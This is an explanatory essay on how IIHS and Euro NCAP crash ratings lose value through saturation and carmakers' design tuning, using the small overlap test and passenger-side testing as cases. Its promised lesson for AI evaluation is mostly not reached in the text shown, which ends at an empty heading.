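# Crash ratings that change their tests to stop carmakers designing to them, and the lesson for AI evaluation

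## Crash ratings and how a fixed test loses its value

A consumer crash rating is a published safety score for a car model, from a body that cannot ban the car but can influence buyers. A written protocol sets out how to run and score each test. Carmakers can read the protocol and design cars to do well in the test. The rating bodies want them to, because this usually makes the cars safer. But once most carmakers have done it, an unchanged test gets worse at separating safe designs from less safe ones. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) have both responded by changing their tests. People who evaluate artificial intelligence have similar trouble with fixed tests, and they have had much less time to try remedies.

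### The two rating bodies

According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three insurance associations founded the institute in 1959 to support others' work on road safety. It became a research organisation a decade later, opened a crash-test centre in Virginia in 1992 and issued its first crash ratings in 1995. More than 100 member insurers fund it in proportion to their premiums, and together they write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Insurers benefit from fewer injuries and have no interest in flattering a particular carmaker. The institute buys its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would.

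Euro NCAP dates from 1997. The British government encouraged its creation, by the account in Road Safety Awards' *The European New Car Assessment Programme*, after almost 20 years without significant change in car safety law. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies support it, and Euro NCAP describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. No maker has to take part. Even so, about 90% of models go through the tests, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*

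A legal standard sets a minimum that every new car must meet, and a rating grades cars above that minimum. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Euro NCAP gives up to five stars, and a car that only just met the legal standard would earn about one. Sometimes the rating test differs from the legal test mainly in speed. A 1996 European Union directive required cars to pass a frontal crash at 56 km/h with part of the front striking a barrier. Euro NCAP and IIHS used the same procedure at 64 km/h, which gives a car about 30% more energy to absorb because energy rises with the square of speed.

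Crash raters influence carmakers through sales. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reported interviews with managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after IIHS had given the Subaru Forester a good grade and the Jeep Patriot a poor one in a new test. Between the week before the announcement and the week after, Forester sales at these dealers rose 14%, from 1,243 to 1,422, while Patriot sales went from 426 to 419. Nearly all the Subaru managers knew their car's grade, compared with only 38% of the Jeep managers. The evidence is thin, since this IIHS study covered only a few weeks of sales and the later week ran into a holiday weekend, but it suggests that a good grade increases sales and a bad one does a carmaker little immediate harm.

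### Why the regulator was slower

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, spent years considering whether to make the same partial-width crash test a legal requirement. Congressional negotiators directed it to work toward such a standard in fiscal year 1997. The White House budget office pressed the matter again in 2001 and wanted an estimate of any safety losses as well as the gains. The agency withdrew the plan in August 2005 and gave its reasons in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection; Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2005).

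One reason was the risk to people in the other car. NHTSA took six models whose IIHS ratings had improved after a redesign and crashed the old and new versions of each into a 1997 Honda Accord. In five of the six pairs, the newer version produced a worse head-injury reading in the Accord's driver dummy, and in four it produced a higher chest acceleration. Carmakers told the agency that they had stiffened front ends to do well in partial-width tests. IIHS answered that some of the redesigned vehicles had also changed in weight and ride height, so the comparison could not isolate stiffness. IIHS had some support from Nolan and Lund's *Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Testing and Its Effect on Vehicle Stiffness*, which had found no significant correlation between front-end stiffness and IIHS's structural grade across 80 vehicles. NHTSA conceded the point about weight and height but held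 that the harm to the Accord's driver mattered whatever its cause.

Six pairs and one target car are too few to show whether the test itself made cars more dangerous to others. But a regulator whose rules bind every carmaker has to consider that possibility, and NHTSA's evidence was incomplete in other ways. Its preliminary estimate of the benefit ranged from 1,300 to 8,000 leg and hip injuries avoided a year. It also had no objective way to convert a crushed footwell into a number of injuries, whereas IIHS engineers could measure the crushing and grade it. According to Kelley Blue Book (2026), IIHS can still adjust its criteria fairly easily, while NHTSA must go through a lengthy policy process with input from industry. IIHS can move faster partly because it doesn't have to prove as much beforehand.

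### The moderate overlap test

IIHS began its ratings in 1995 with the moderate overlap test, in which a car travels at 40 mph (64 km/h) into a barrier with a crushable aluminium honeycomb face. The barrier overlaps 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the forces are similar to those in a crash between two cars of equal weight, each going just under 40 mph. The original test used one dummy, the size of an average man, in the driver's seat.

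Engineers grade how far the structure has pushed into the space where people sit, how much stress sensors recorded on the dummy's head, neck, chest, legs and feet, and how the dummy moved. Movement matters because real drivers differ in size and posture. The engineers track it using film and the smears of greasepaint that the dummy's head and knees leave on the interior.

The test puts unusual strain on the structure because less than half of the front end has to absorb all the energy. The crumple zone needs to give way before the passenger compartment behind it. If the compartment is weaker, it collapses before the crumple zone has absorbed all the energy it can. Nolan and Lund saw this in the 1995 Ford Contour, whose footwell buckled while part of the front end could still have absorbed more energy. In the 1995 Ford Taurus, the front end crushed completely and the compartment stayed nearly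 intact.

Carmakers quickly learned to do well on the test. Of the 14 cars from model year 1995 in Nolan and Lund's list of structural grades, two were good, five acceptable, three marginal and four poor. Of the 15 cars from model year 2000, nine were good and none was poor. The Toyota Avalon rose from marginal to acceptable to good over two redesigns, and the deepest intrusion into its footwell fell from 26 cm to 15 cm. By model year 2013, nearly every new vehicle earned a good rating.

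The fleet on the road took longer to improve. HLDI's *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019), from the institute's insurance-data affiliate, reports that good-rated models made up 39% of the rated cars on the road in 1995 and 83% in 2018. With unrated cars included, the 2018 figure was 64%. Makers responded faster to later tests. Cars with a good grade for roof strength reached 38% of all registered vehicles nine years after that test began, while a similar share took about 17 years for the moderate overlap test.

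Drivers of better-rated cars seem to have been more likely to survive crashes, though how much more likely is open to dispute. IIHS calculates that the driver of a good-rated model is 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than the driver of a poor-rated one. NHTSA criticised an earlier IIHS figure of 74% because the analysis did not examine how ratings correlated with the age and weight of the cars or the age and sex of the drivers.

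Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that better performance in the moderate overlap test saved 24,920 lives between 1999 and 2024. For each year they calculated

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

where F is the number of deaths in relevant crashes, E the proportion by which the death rate in good-rated cars falls below that in other rated cars, G the good-rated share of rated cars that year and G₀ the share in 1999. To take round numbers: with 1,000 deaths, a death rate 20% lower in good-rated cars and a share that has grown from 40% to 80%, the formula gives about 95 lives. Nearly everything hangs on E. The researchers calculated it separately for belted people (19%) and unbelted people (44%), but did not adjust it for the driver's age or sex or for the weight of the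 car. If careful drivers tend to buy good-rated cars, the formula credits some of their caution to the test. It would take a very large error of this kind to wipe out the benefit, but the total is an institute's estimate of its own success and best read as an order of magnitude.

### Three ways to lose value

By 2013 the moderate overlap test had reached saturation, the state in which nearly every product gets the top score and the test no longer tells them apart. The grades alone are enough to establish saturation, but not to explain it. Much of the rise in grades came from a real improvement, stronger compartments, but the grade still gave a buyer no help in choosing between two new cars.

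Design tuning, a different fault, means improving a product under the exact conditions of a test without an equal improvement under similar, untested conditions. It does not require cheating. IIHS writes that manufacturers design vehicles "with our tests in mind", and an engineer with a limited budget for steel will put it where the barrier hits. Evaluators cannot detect tuning from official grades, because a tuned car and a thoroughly improved one score alike. They have to test the same car under a close variation that its maker had no reason to prepare for, and preferably do the same with a model that predates the official test. If the old model did about equally well in both conditions and the new one is much better only in the official one, tuning is the likely explanation. One natural variation is to test the opposite side of the car. IIHS later found that some improvements on the driver's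 side had not carried over to the passenger's.

A test can also lose value even as cars become safer, because the crashes that still hurt people change. Suppose the tested kind of crash causes 60 of every 100 deaths, and better design halves that number. The other kinds still cause 40 deaths, which is now 57% of the total, so the test covers less than half of the problem. Changes in traffic can have the same effect. NHTSA's side-impact test uses a moving barrier from the early 1980s, when most vehicles on American roads were ordinary cars, and the barrier's front edge sits below the dummies' heads. As tall sport utility vehicles and pickups became more common, they brought a risk of head injury that this barrier could not reproduce. Researchers can detect such shifts only from records of real crashes. Cicchino cites a 2009 study of vehicles with good moderate overlap ratings, which found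 that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed belted front-seat occupants involved only a small part of the front end.

These faults are easy to confuse, especially when a new test appears and most cars fail it. When IIHS introduced its side test in 2003, with a barrier as tall as a sport utility vehicle, only about one vehicle in five earned a good rating and nearly all the others were rated poor. NHTSA had already been rating side protection for several years. The low grades could mean that makers had tuned their cars to the government's barrier, or that they had never worked on protecting heads from a tall vehicle, since no test had measured it. The same caution applies to the small overlap test of 2012, in which a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Most vehicles did badly at first because the main crumple structures sit in the middle half of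 the front end, and a crash at the corner largely misses them.

Whether a car's unequal results in two tests count as tuning to the official test depends on how similar the tests are. A mirror image of the official test is surely similar enough. A crash at 25% overlap instead of 40% is arguable, and a roof-crush test is too different. Without a judgement about how similar the tests must be, almost any weakness in a car could be called tuning.

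### Lock-in

A test can stay in use after it has lost its value. One reason is lock-in, where an early test persists because products, rules and comparisons have come to depend on it. NHTSA has run its own consumer ratings since the late 1970s, with a frontal test in which the full width of the car hits a rigid wall at 35 mph. By the 1990s most vehicles did well in it. NHTSA announced in *Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005), after a review and public comment, that it would keep the procedure, the speed and the dummies. It introduced tougher criteria with the 2011 models.

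Private raters can also keep a test too long. IIHS ran its moderate overlap test with only a driver dummy until 2022, when it added a second dummy in the back seat. That was nine years after virtually every new model had earned the top grade. By 2005, European and Australian law and the consumer ratings of Europe, Australia and Japan were also based on the same barrier procedure. This made results easier to compare across countries, but it also gave many people an interest in keeping the procedure unchanged.

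There are better reasons for some of this persistence. A redesign can make a car perform worse. The Nissan Quest minivan's rating for structure dropped from acceptable to poor between its 1996 and 1999 models, after Nissan added a second sliding door whose frame buckled in the crash. A test that every car passes may still discourage such mistakes. Carmakers also need time to respond to a new test. Honda told NHTSA that it considered its new crash-compatible front structure for a vehicle only at a complete redesign, so a rating body that changed its tests too often would be grading cars whose designers had no chance to respond. Each change also costs money for research and new crashes, and means that new grades can't be compared with earlier ones. The question, for cars and then for AI systems, is whether changing a test fixes saturation, tuning and a mismatch with the crashes that still hurt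 people, and whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

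## The 2012 small overlap test on the driver's side

### Serious injuries in well-rated cars

People kept dying in frontal crashes of cars that had good grades in the moderate overlap test. Brumbelow and Zuby, two IIHS researchers, studied federal crash files from 2000 to 2006 to find out how. *Full Frontal Crashes* (Zuby, 2009) describes their sample of 116 drivers and front passengers who died or were seriously injured despite wearing seat belts. IIHS had rated all of their vehicles good, and all but one of the vehicles also had four or five stars in the government's full-width test.

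The researchers sorted the cases by the damage to each vehicle. Only 6% of the people had been in full-width crashes like the government's test, and none of them had died. Zuby thought the results would have been different 20 or 30 years earlier, when that test was new. Moderate overlap crashes accounted for 24%. The cabin had given way badly in about half of these, but at speeds well above the 40 mph of IIHS's own test. Small overlap crashes, in which roughly a fifth of the front end or less took the impact, made up another 24%. They were also the most destructive, accounting for 43% of all the crashes in which the structure had pushed far into the cabin.

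Other kinds of crash offered a weaker basis for a new test. Centre impacts with trees and poles accounted for 19% of the cases, and in nearly all of these the cabin held up. IIHS had crashed some good-rated vehicles into a 10-inch pole for research, but the injuries predicted from the dummy's readings did not match the chest and abdominal injuries of real people. In 14 cases the vehicle had run partly or wholly under a truck or a taller passenger vehicle, and better guards on trucks were needed at least as much as a new test of cars. Small overlap crashes were common, and it seemed that better car design could protect people in them.

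The 24% figure is based on about 28 people, so five cases more or fewer would shift it by four points. Prasad, Dalmotas and German (2014) put the share much lower in *An Examination of Crash and NASS Data to Evaluate the Field Relevance*. They estimated that crashes like the eventual IIHS test made up 3% to 8% of fatal crashes and 4.6% to 9% of frontal crashes with serious injuries. The carmakers' trade association paid for a follow-up, *The Incidence and Severity of Small Overlap Frontal Crashes in NASS-CDS*, which explained the method again. They compared the damage in real crashes with the damage to cars that IIHS had crashed. Of 746 belted drivers killed or seriously injured in newer vehicles, 31 (about 4%) had been in crashes that matched the IIHS test well. Another 26 had been in crashes that matched it moderately, which brings the share to about 8%.

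Brumbelow and Zuby counted every crash in which the main force passed outside the car's main front beams, whether or not the damage resembled that from the IIHS test. They also excluded people whose only serious injuries were to the arms or legs. The choice of vehicles doesn't seem to explain the gap between their estimate and that of Prasad and colleagues, who got much the same range when they repeated their count for cars with good moderate overlap grades. Brumbelow and Zuby's estimate is best read as covering a broad family of crashes, and the Prasad estimate as covering close copies of a particular test. Researchers for the German insurers classed 485 of 1,930 frontal collisions, about a quarter, as small overlaps, but judged that these crashes mattered little for deaths and a great deal for leg injuries.

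### What happens in a crash at the corner

Two steel beams called longitudinal rails run forward from a modern car's cabin at about bumper height. They support the engine and crumple to absorb energy. Their front ends are set in from the car's sides, which leaves about 20% of the car's width on each side with no energy-absorbing structure, according to *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (Sherwood et al., 2013).

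In the IIHS test, a car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) hits a barrier that overlaps a quarter of its width on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) specifies a steel plate about 1.5 metres high, whose edge nearest the middle of the car curves away with a radius of 15 cm. Unlike the crushable barrier in the moderate overlap test, the plate absorbs almost no energy, so the car has to absorb the energy of the crash.

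In *Structural Design Considerations for a Lightweighted Vehicle to Achieve "Good" Rating in IIHS Small Overlap*, Singh traced how the weaker cars failed. The rail misses the barrier and does little to slow the car. The barrier hits the front wheel instead, and the suspension arms, steering links and drive shaft break. The wheel then moves back into the hinge pillar, the post that carries the front door. The windscreen pillar above it and the sill below the door collapse, and the footwell, dashboard and steering column move into the driver's space.

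The car also slides sideways off the barrier while the driver's body keeps moving straight ahead, so the driver moves forward and towards the door relative to the car. Meanwhile, the collapsing structure pushes the steering wheel and its airbag towards the middle of the car. The driver's head may then slip past the airbag into the gap beside the door, where the windscreen pillar is moving inwards.

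### Choosing the barrier

An earlier study of 21 real-world small overlap crashes had found cars that hit trees or poles and cars that hit an oncoming vehicle, either head-on or at a slight angle. Sherwood and colleagues tested whether a single barrier test could represent all of these. They ran 16 full-scale crashes at 64 km/h with a Ford Fusion, a Mitsubishi Galant and a Volvo S60, each in up to six configurations. In two configurations the car collided with another car, either straight on or at 15 degrees. The other four used fixed barriers: a flat rigid plate with a tight corner, a similar plate with a more rounded corner, a rigid pole, and the crushable barrier from the moderate overlap test, shifted to cover only 20% of the car's width.

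The force took much the same path every time, past the rail and through the wheel into the cabin, though the severity differed. The tight-cornered plate generally did the most damage to the cabin, but the cars slid sideways less than they did in collisions with other cars. They also slid too little against the crushable barrier, and that test was mild. The pole made the cars slide realistically but was too gentle to test the strength of the cabin. The plate with the rounded corner, at 25% overlap, was the best compromise, although the cars still moved sideways less than in the angled collision.

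The Volvo S60 did best in every configuration it went through. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that features which help in one kind of small overlap crash will help in the others. The S60's results support this less than they seem to, because Volvo had run its own small overlap tests since the late 1980s, as Claims Journal reported, and used the results when designing new models. They show that a car from a company with long experience of corner crashes can handle several versions of them, but not that a car whose maker has prepared for one particular steel plate will do the same. No car in the experiment could have shown that, because they were all designed before the test existed.

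### The first eleven cars

The development crashes had exposed a limitation of the dummy. Its head hit nothing hard in any of the 16 crashes, yet in real small overlap crashes the head is the second most frequently injured part of the body. Dummies are stiffer than people and move less, and every dummy starts from the same measured position.

IIHS therefore has engineers grade the cabin and the dummy's movement as well as the dummy's sensor readings, as in the moderate overlap test. Under IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012), a car's grade for restraints and dummy movement depends on how many demerits it collects. It gets one if the centre of the steering wheel moves more than 10 cm sideways, two if the head slips past the front airbag with little or no restraint, and two if no side airbag protects the head. A car with one demerit still gets a good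 grade for this part of the test, but it gets a poor grade if it has six demerits or if a door opens.

IIHS published its first results in August 2012, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G was acceptable. The other eight did badly despite their price. The Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ and Volkswagen CC were marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4, Lexus IS and Lexus ES were poor.

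Claims Journal describes several failures. In the Lexus IS, the structure came up to ten times as far into the cabin as in the Volvo and trapped the dummy's left foot. The Volkswagen's driver door came off its hinges, which IIHS had never seen in one of its tests. In the Lincoln, the dummy's head and chest missed the front airbag completely. Side airbags might have made up for this, but carmakers had programmed them mainly for side impacts, and in seven of the cars at least one didn't deploy.

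All 11 cars nonetheless got good grades for the risk of head, neck and chest injury, based on readings from the dummy's sensors. With those readings alone, IIHS could not have separated the Volvo from the Lincoln on upper-body protection. Engineers told the cars apart in large part by watching film of the crashes and measuring bent metal.

Later groups did no better than the first eleven cars, which were a small sample from one part of the market. About 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested early in the programme earned a good grade and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

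### How carmakers rebuilt the front corner

IIHS used its awards to put pressure on carmakers in stages. For 2013, a car could still win Top Safety Pick whatever its small overlap grade, but the new, higher award, Top Safety Pick+, required a grade of good or acceptable. Only 13 vehicles qualified at the start of that award year (IIHS, *Safety gains ground*, 2014). From 2014 on, both awards required a good or acceptable grade. The number of models with either award then rose from 39 to 71 in one year, even though IIHS had also tightened the automatic braking requirement for the higher award.

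By November 2014, 13 carmakers had redesigned models to do better in the test. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, compared eight models before and after such changes and examined 36 redesigned models in all. They found three strategies:

- **Reinforcing the cabin.** Carmakers strengthened the door frame and the posts around it so that the wheel could not push them back. All the redesigns included some of this.
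- **Adding structure that catches the barrier.** A longer bumper beam or an extra bracket gives the barrier something to push against, and the car glances off sideways. About a third of the redesigns used it.
- **Giving the force another route.** A stronger side frame under the front wing, tied into the main rail, absorbs some of the energy that would otherwise go into the wheel.

In the eight pairs, the structure pushed 6 to 45 cm less far into the cabin than before. The cars with the most changes improved the most, and half of the models with the least intrusion combined all three strategies.

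Each strategy also changed how the crash affected the driver. A stiff cabin on an otherwise unchanged front end stops more abruptly, so the belts and airbags have to slow the driver harder. A car that glances off the barrier loses less speed, but the driver ends up further towards the door and is more likely to miss the airbag. Mueller and colleagues found three cases in which the carmaker had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough and the dummy's risk of injury went up. A grade for structure alone would have rewarded these cars for reducing one risk while increasing another.

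Other redesigns worked well all round. The Honda CR-V was rated marginal in 2012, with more than a foot (30 cm) of intrusion. Honda changed the front end, the cabin and the restraints for the 2015 model, which earned a good rating with at most 5 inches (13 cm) of intrusion. The Toyota Prius v went from one of the worst results IIHS had recorded to low intrusion and low injury readings after Toyota strengthened the structure and lengthened the side curtain airbag.

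The 2015 Kia Sedona minivan improved its result without any change to its body. IIHS first tested it with the doors unlocked, because owners could switch off the automatic locking. The driver's door opened, and without the door to help carry the load, the cabin crushed much further. Kia then made the automatic locking permanent, and the Sedona earned a good grade when IIHS repeated the test with the doors locked. Because the locking is permanent, an owner's doors will also be locked in a real crash.

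The steel needed to strengthen the corner was cheap. In a study funded by NHTSA, Singh's engineering firm reworked a computer model of a lightweight midsize sedan until it reached a good grade for structure. The changes added 6.9 kg to the body and $26.88 to the cost of making each car, assuming production of 200,000 cars a year. This estimate is for one simulated design and covers making the parts and assembling them into the body, but not new airbags, engineering time or crash tests. Even so, the cost of materials is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

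Evidence is limited on whether the stronger corners helped in crashes that differed from the test. NHTSA was developing an angled test, in which a heavy moving barrier with a crushable face strikes a stationary car at about 90 km/h and 35% overlap. Prasad and colleagues report that the agency's researchers compared five cars that had won Top Safety Pick+ with 14 that had not. The award winners generally had less intrusion, so the benefit of their stronger structure carried over to the angled crash. But the dummies' injury risks were similar in both groups, apparently because the protection from belts and airbags did not carry over.

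New cars improved gradually. Two years into the programme, IIHS's *Range of ratings* (2014) reported that 19 of the 32 small cars tested were good or acceptable and 13 were marginal or poor. The small overlap test still distinguished between new cars at that point, but the moderate overlap test did not. By 2023 almost every new vehicle earned a good grade, and the small overlap test was saturated too.

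### Deaths on the road

*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examined whether drivers of better-rated cars were more likely to survive frontal crashes. It compared driver death rates across the four grades for crashes from 2012 to 2020. Each rate was the number of drivers who died in frontal crashes divided by the number involved in frontal crashes that police had recorded. The paper adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

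Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal cars, though the 5% figure was not statistically significant. Moving from marginal to acceptable seems to have mattered much more than moving from acceptable to good, so IIHS's decision to accept either of the top two grades for its awards looks reasonable. Across all types of crashes, drivers of good-rated cars had a 6% lower risk of death, according to Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*.

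The main limitation is that federal crash records do not contain enough information to pick out small overlap crashes. Teoh and Monfort had to use all frontal crashes, including many that the test does not represent. IIHS argues that the benefit in small overlap crashes alone is probably much larger. Some arithmetic shows how much larger it would have to be. If small overlap crashes cause a share *s* of frontal deaths, and a better design prevents a proportion *r* of those deaths, then total frontal deaths fall by

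s × r

With Brumbelow and Zuby's 24% for *s*, a 12% reduction requires *r* to be 50%, meaning good cars would have to prevent half of the deaths in small overlap crashes. That is a lot, but conceivable. With the upper estimate of 8% from Prasad and colleagues, preventing every such death would reduce the total by only 8%. If their estimate is right, the rest of the 12% must have another cause. Stronger cabins may also protect people in other frontal crashes, as Zuby predicted in 2009, or good-rated cars and their drivers may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to small overlap protection.

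Seat belt use is a known difference of this second kind. Schumacher and colleagues found that people in lower-rated vehicles wore belts less often, and Teoh and Monfort do not list belt use among their controls. Belt use may therefore account for some of the 12%. The study could also understate the benefit. Good-rated cars are more likely to have automatic braking, which prevents many minor crashes. Their remaining crashes would be more severe on average, making the cars look worse than they are. Teoh and Monfort both work for IIHS, which paid for the study. A modest benefit is likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

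The institute's estimate of lives saved depends on a larger effect than the 12% that Teoh and Monfort found. Schumacher and colleagues credit the driver's-side test with saving 3,592 people up to 2024, of whom 2,015 wore belts and 1,577 did not. They used the same largely unadjusted method as for the moderate overlap test, and calculated that death rates in good-rated cars were 20% lower for belted people and 25% lower for unbelted people. If the true effect were 12%, the total would fall to roughly half. Even the full total is about a seventh of their total for the moderate overlap test. The newer test has been in use for fewer years, and it addressed crashes that remained after the larger problem had shrunk.

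### Tuning or an untested area

Tuning to the 40% test probably didn't cause the low grades of 2012, even though cars that earned top marks when 40% of the front hit a barrier collapsed when 25% did. In 1993, two years before IIHS issued its first ratings, researchers in Sweden reported that severe crashes with partial overlap made up only 3% of frontal crashes but caused 14% of the moderate or worse injuries, as Prasad and colleagues recount. Cars already had weak corners then. Their rails sat well inside the car's width, and no official test loaded the space outside them.

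The two IIHS tests also differ too much for a clean comparison, because they use different overlaps and only one has a crushable barrier. Sherwood and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they used the crushable barrier at 20% overlap. Cars did comparatively well in that configuration. It was the only one in which the Fusion's airbag held the dummy's head steadily, and the only one without a high injury reading. These results fit a general weakness at the corner better than a narrow adaptation to 40% overlap, though a crushable barrier is easier on any car. A firmer answer would require crashing models from before 1995 and their successors in both tests.

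The ratings may still have prolonged the neglect of small overlap crashes. Volvo's engineers published a test with 35% overlap and a rigid barrier in the 1990s, but few others adopted it. Prasad and colleagues suggest this may have been because the 40% test arrived in Europe and the United States. An engineer at another company who wanted to strengthen the corner of a car would have had to ask for money and weight that no rating rewarded. Once a rating did reward it, 13 carmakers spent the money and added the weight within about two years. The 2012 results are therefore better described as a gap in testing than as tuning to the existing tests, but carmakers had less reason to work on small overlap crashes while the ratings measured other kinds.

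The new test made a much simpler kind of tuning possible because it struck only the driver's corner of the car. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that good protection there did not always extend to the passenger's side.

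## The passenger's side: cars strengthened only where they were tested

A few years after the driver's-side test began, IIHS engineers noticed cars with extra structure at the front left corner and none at the front right. They saw this "frequently enough" to start crashing cars on the passenger's side, IIHS spokesman Russ Rader said in Mays's *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* (2015). About 17% of the vehicle occupants who died in 2013 were front-seat passengers.

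### Seven small SUVs

IIHS published its results in June 2016. Its engineers repeated the driver's-side test on the right front corner of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side grades, using the same barrier, speed and overlap. No rating had ever covered that corner, so the crash worked as a held-out test, one whose exact content the developer did not have while building the product.

The comparison is close to a controlled experiment on design tuning, because the car model, speed and barrier stayed the same. But a front passenger has a bigger airbag than the driver and no steering wheel or pedals, so intrusion is a better measure of tuning than the overall grade.

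| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Appearance of the front structure | Intrusion on the passenger's side compared with the driver's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Symmetrical | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Much more |
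| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | Asymmetrical | 10 inches (25 cm) more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Symmetrical | Much more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | Asymmetrical | 13 inches (33 cm) more |

The RAV4's passenger door opened in the crash, and the Rogue's hinge pillar tore off. The reason was visible under the RAV4's bumper cover. A piece of structure tied the end of the bumper to the main rail on the left, but Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* shows no such piece on the right.

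The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but crushed much further on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different material, or steel a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side only. Engineers can't see such changes from outside, so they could not have found the weakness without crashing the cars.

Six of the seven SUVs got a lower grade on the passenger's side, but that count overstates how much carmakers designed to the test. The Encore lost its good grade because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags, although the structure held up equally well on both sides. The CX-5 got the same acceptable grade as the Encore with a much weaker right side. By intrusion, four of the seven were clearly stronger on the side that IIHS tested. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS small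 overlap tests*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) also named intrusion as the main reason for the different grades.

The RAV4's history strengthens the case. IIHS rated its driver's side poor in 2013, according to an archived newspaper report, News Sniffer's *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*. Toyota then improved that side enough for the 2015 model to earn a good grade, but did not do the same for the passenger's side, which was rated poor. A passenger-side test of the 2013 model would make the evidence stronger, but the sequence is hard to explain unless Toyota tuned the car to the test.

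Ford similarly gave the four-door crew cab of its F-150 pickup structural reinforcements that helped it earn a good small overlap grade, but left them out of the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors. After discovering this in 2015, IIHS decided to test the two most popular versions of each large pickup, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Status Report*.

### Innocent explanations

Some differences between the driver's and passenger's sides are unrelated to the test. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's footwell. The passenger's footwell has no such bracing, and it is where the CR-V and the Tucson had their deepest passenger-side intrusion.

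Results also vary between crashes of two copies of the same car. IIHS considers the gaps in the CR-V and the Tucson small enough that this variation could explain them. In *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, the software engineer Dan Luu gives an example of a failure that a single crash missed. IIHS crashed the Dodge Dart twice because the cameras inside the car lost power the first time. The driver's door stayed shut in the first crash, but in the second its hinges tore away and it opened.

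The choice of cars also biases the comparison slightly. IIHS picked only models with a good driver's-side grade, and some of them may have been lucky in that one crash. Those models would probably do a little worse in any repeat, whichever side hit the barrier. But neither luck nor the bracing around the pedals is likely to explain an extra 10 or 13 inches of intrusion.

Carmakers also had a legitimate reason to start with the driver's side, since every crash involves a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. David Zuby of IIHS said the institute had encouraged quick driver's-side fixes if they let makers improve more vehicles. Toyota likewise said in Meier's *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (2016) that it had improved the driver's side immediately because re-engineering both sides would have taken longer. It said that vehicles on its new platform,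 beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both sides.

This explains why carmakers tuned their cars, and it may justify the decision. A driver's-side fix in 2014 could well have saved more people than a symmetrical redesign in 2018. Weight was another reason not to strengthen both sides, at least for some vehicles. Porsche engineers told Jalopnik's reporter that changes made for the small overlap test had added 110 pounds (50 kg) to the Cayenne. Still, a buyer who saw a good grade in 2015 could not have known that the passenger might be much less safe than the driver.

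The Tucson fits Toyota's account. Its previous version had a poor small overlap grade, and Hyundai's complete redesign for 2016 protected both sides. Other new designs fit the account less well. Luu lists two Volkswagen models introduced in 2015, three years after the driver's-side test began. Both earned good grades for the driver but only acceptable ones for the passenger. A Hyundai model introduced in 2017 had a good driver's-side grade from the start but needed two rounds of changes to earn one on the passenger's side. Some carmakers evidently favoured the tested side even when designing a car from scratch.

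### Why the moderate overlap test gave a different result

IIHS also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older moderate overlap test. Both would have earned a good grade and performed much as they had on the driver's side. The RAV4's right side therefore held up in one kind of frontal crash but failed badly in another.

Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, wasn't surprised. Carmakers sell many of these models around the world. In countries where the driver sits on the right, moderate overlap tests strike the right side, so a carmaker that wants good results everywhere has to strengthen both sides, even though each rating body tests only one. IIHS was the only organisation running a small overlap test, so nobody was testing the right side in that kind of crash.

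If Mueller is right, testers with different habits can prevent tuning without planning to, as long as the same product must satisfy them all. None of them has to keep a secret or run extra tests, but this protection disappears if they all follow exactly the same procedure.

However, the evidence for it is thin. IIHS checked only two cars, and they might have done well for other reasons. A moderate overlap crash loads one of the main rails, which a car has on both sides anyway. Carmakers had also had 20 years to build protection against that crash into complete redesigns, compared with about three years for the small overlap test. Crashing a model sold only in countries where the driver sits on the left would have helped separate these explanations.

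### The official ratings

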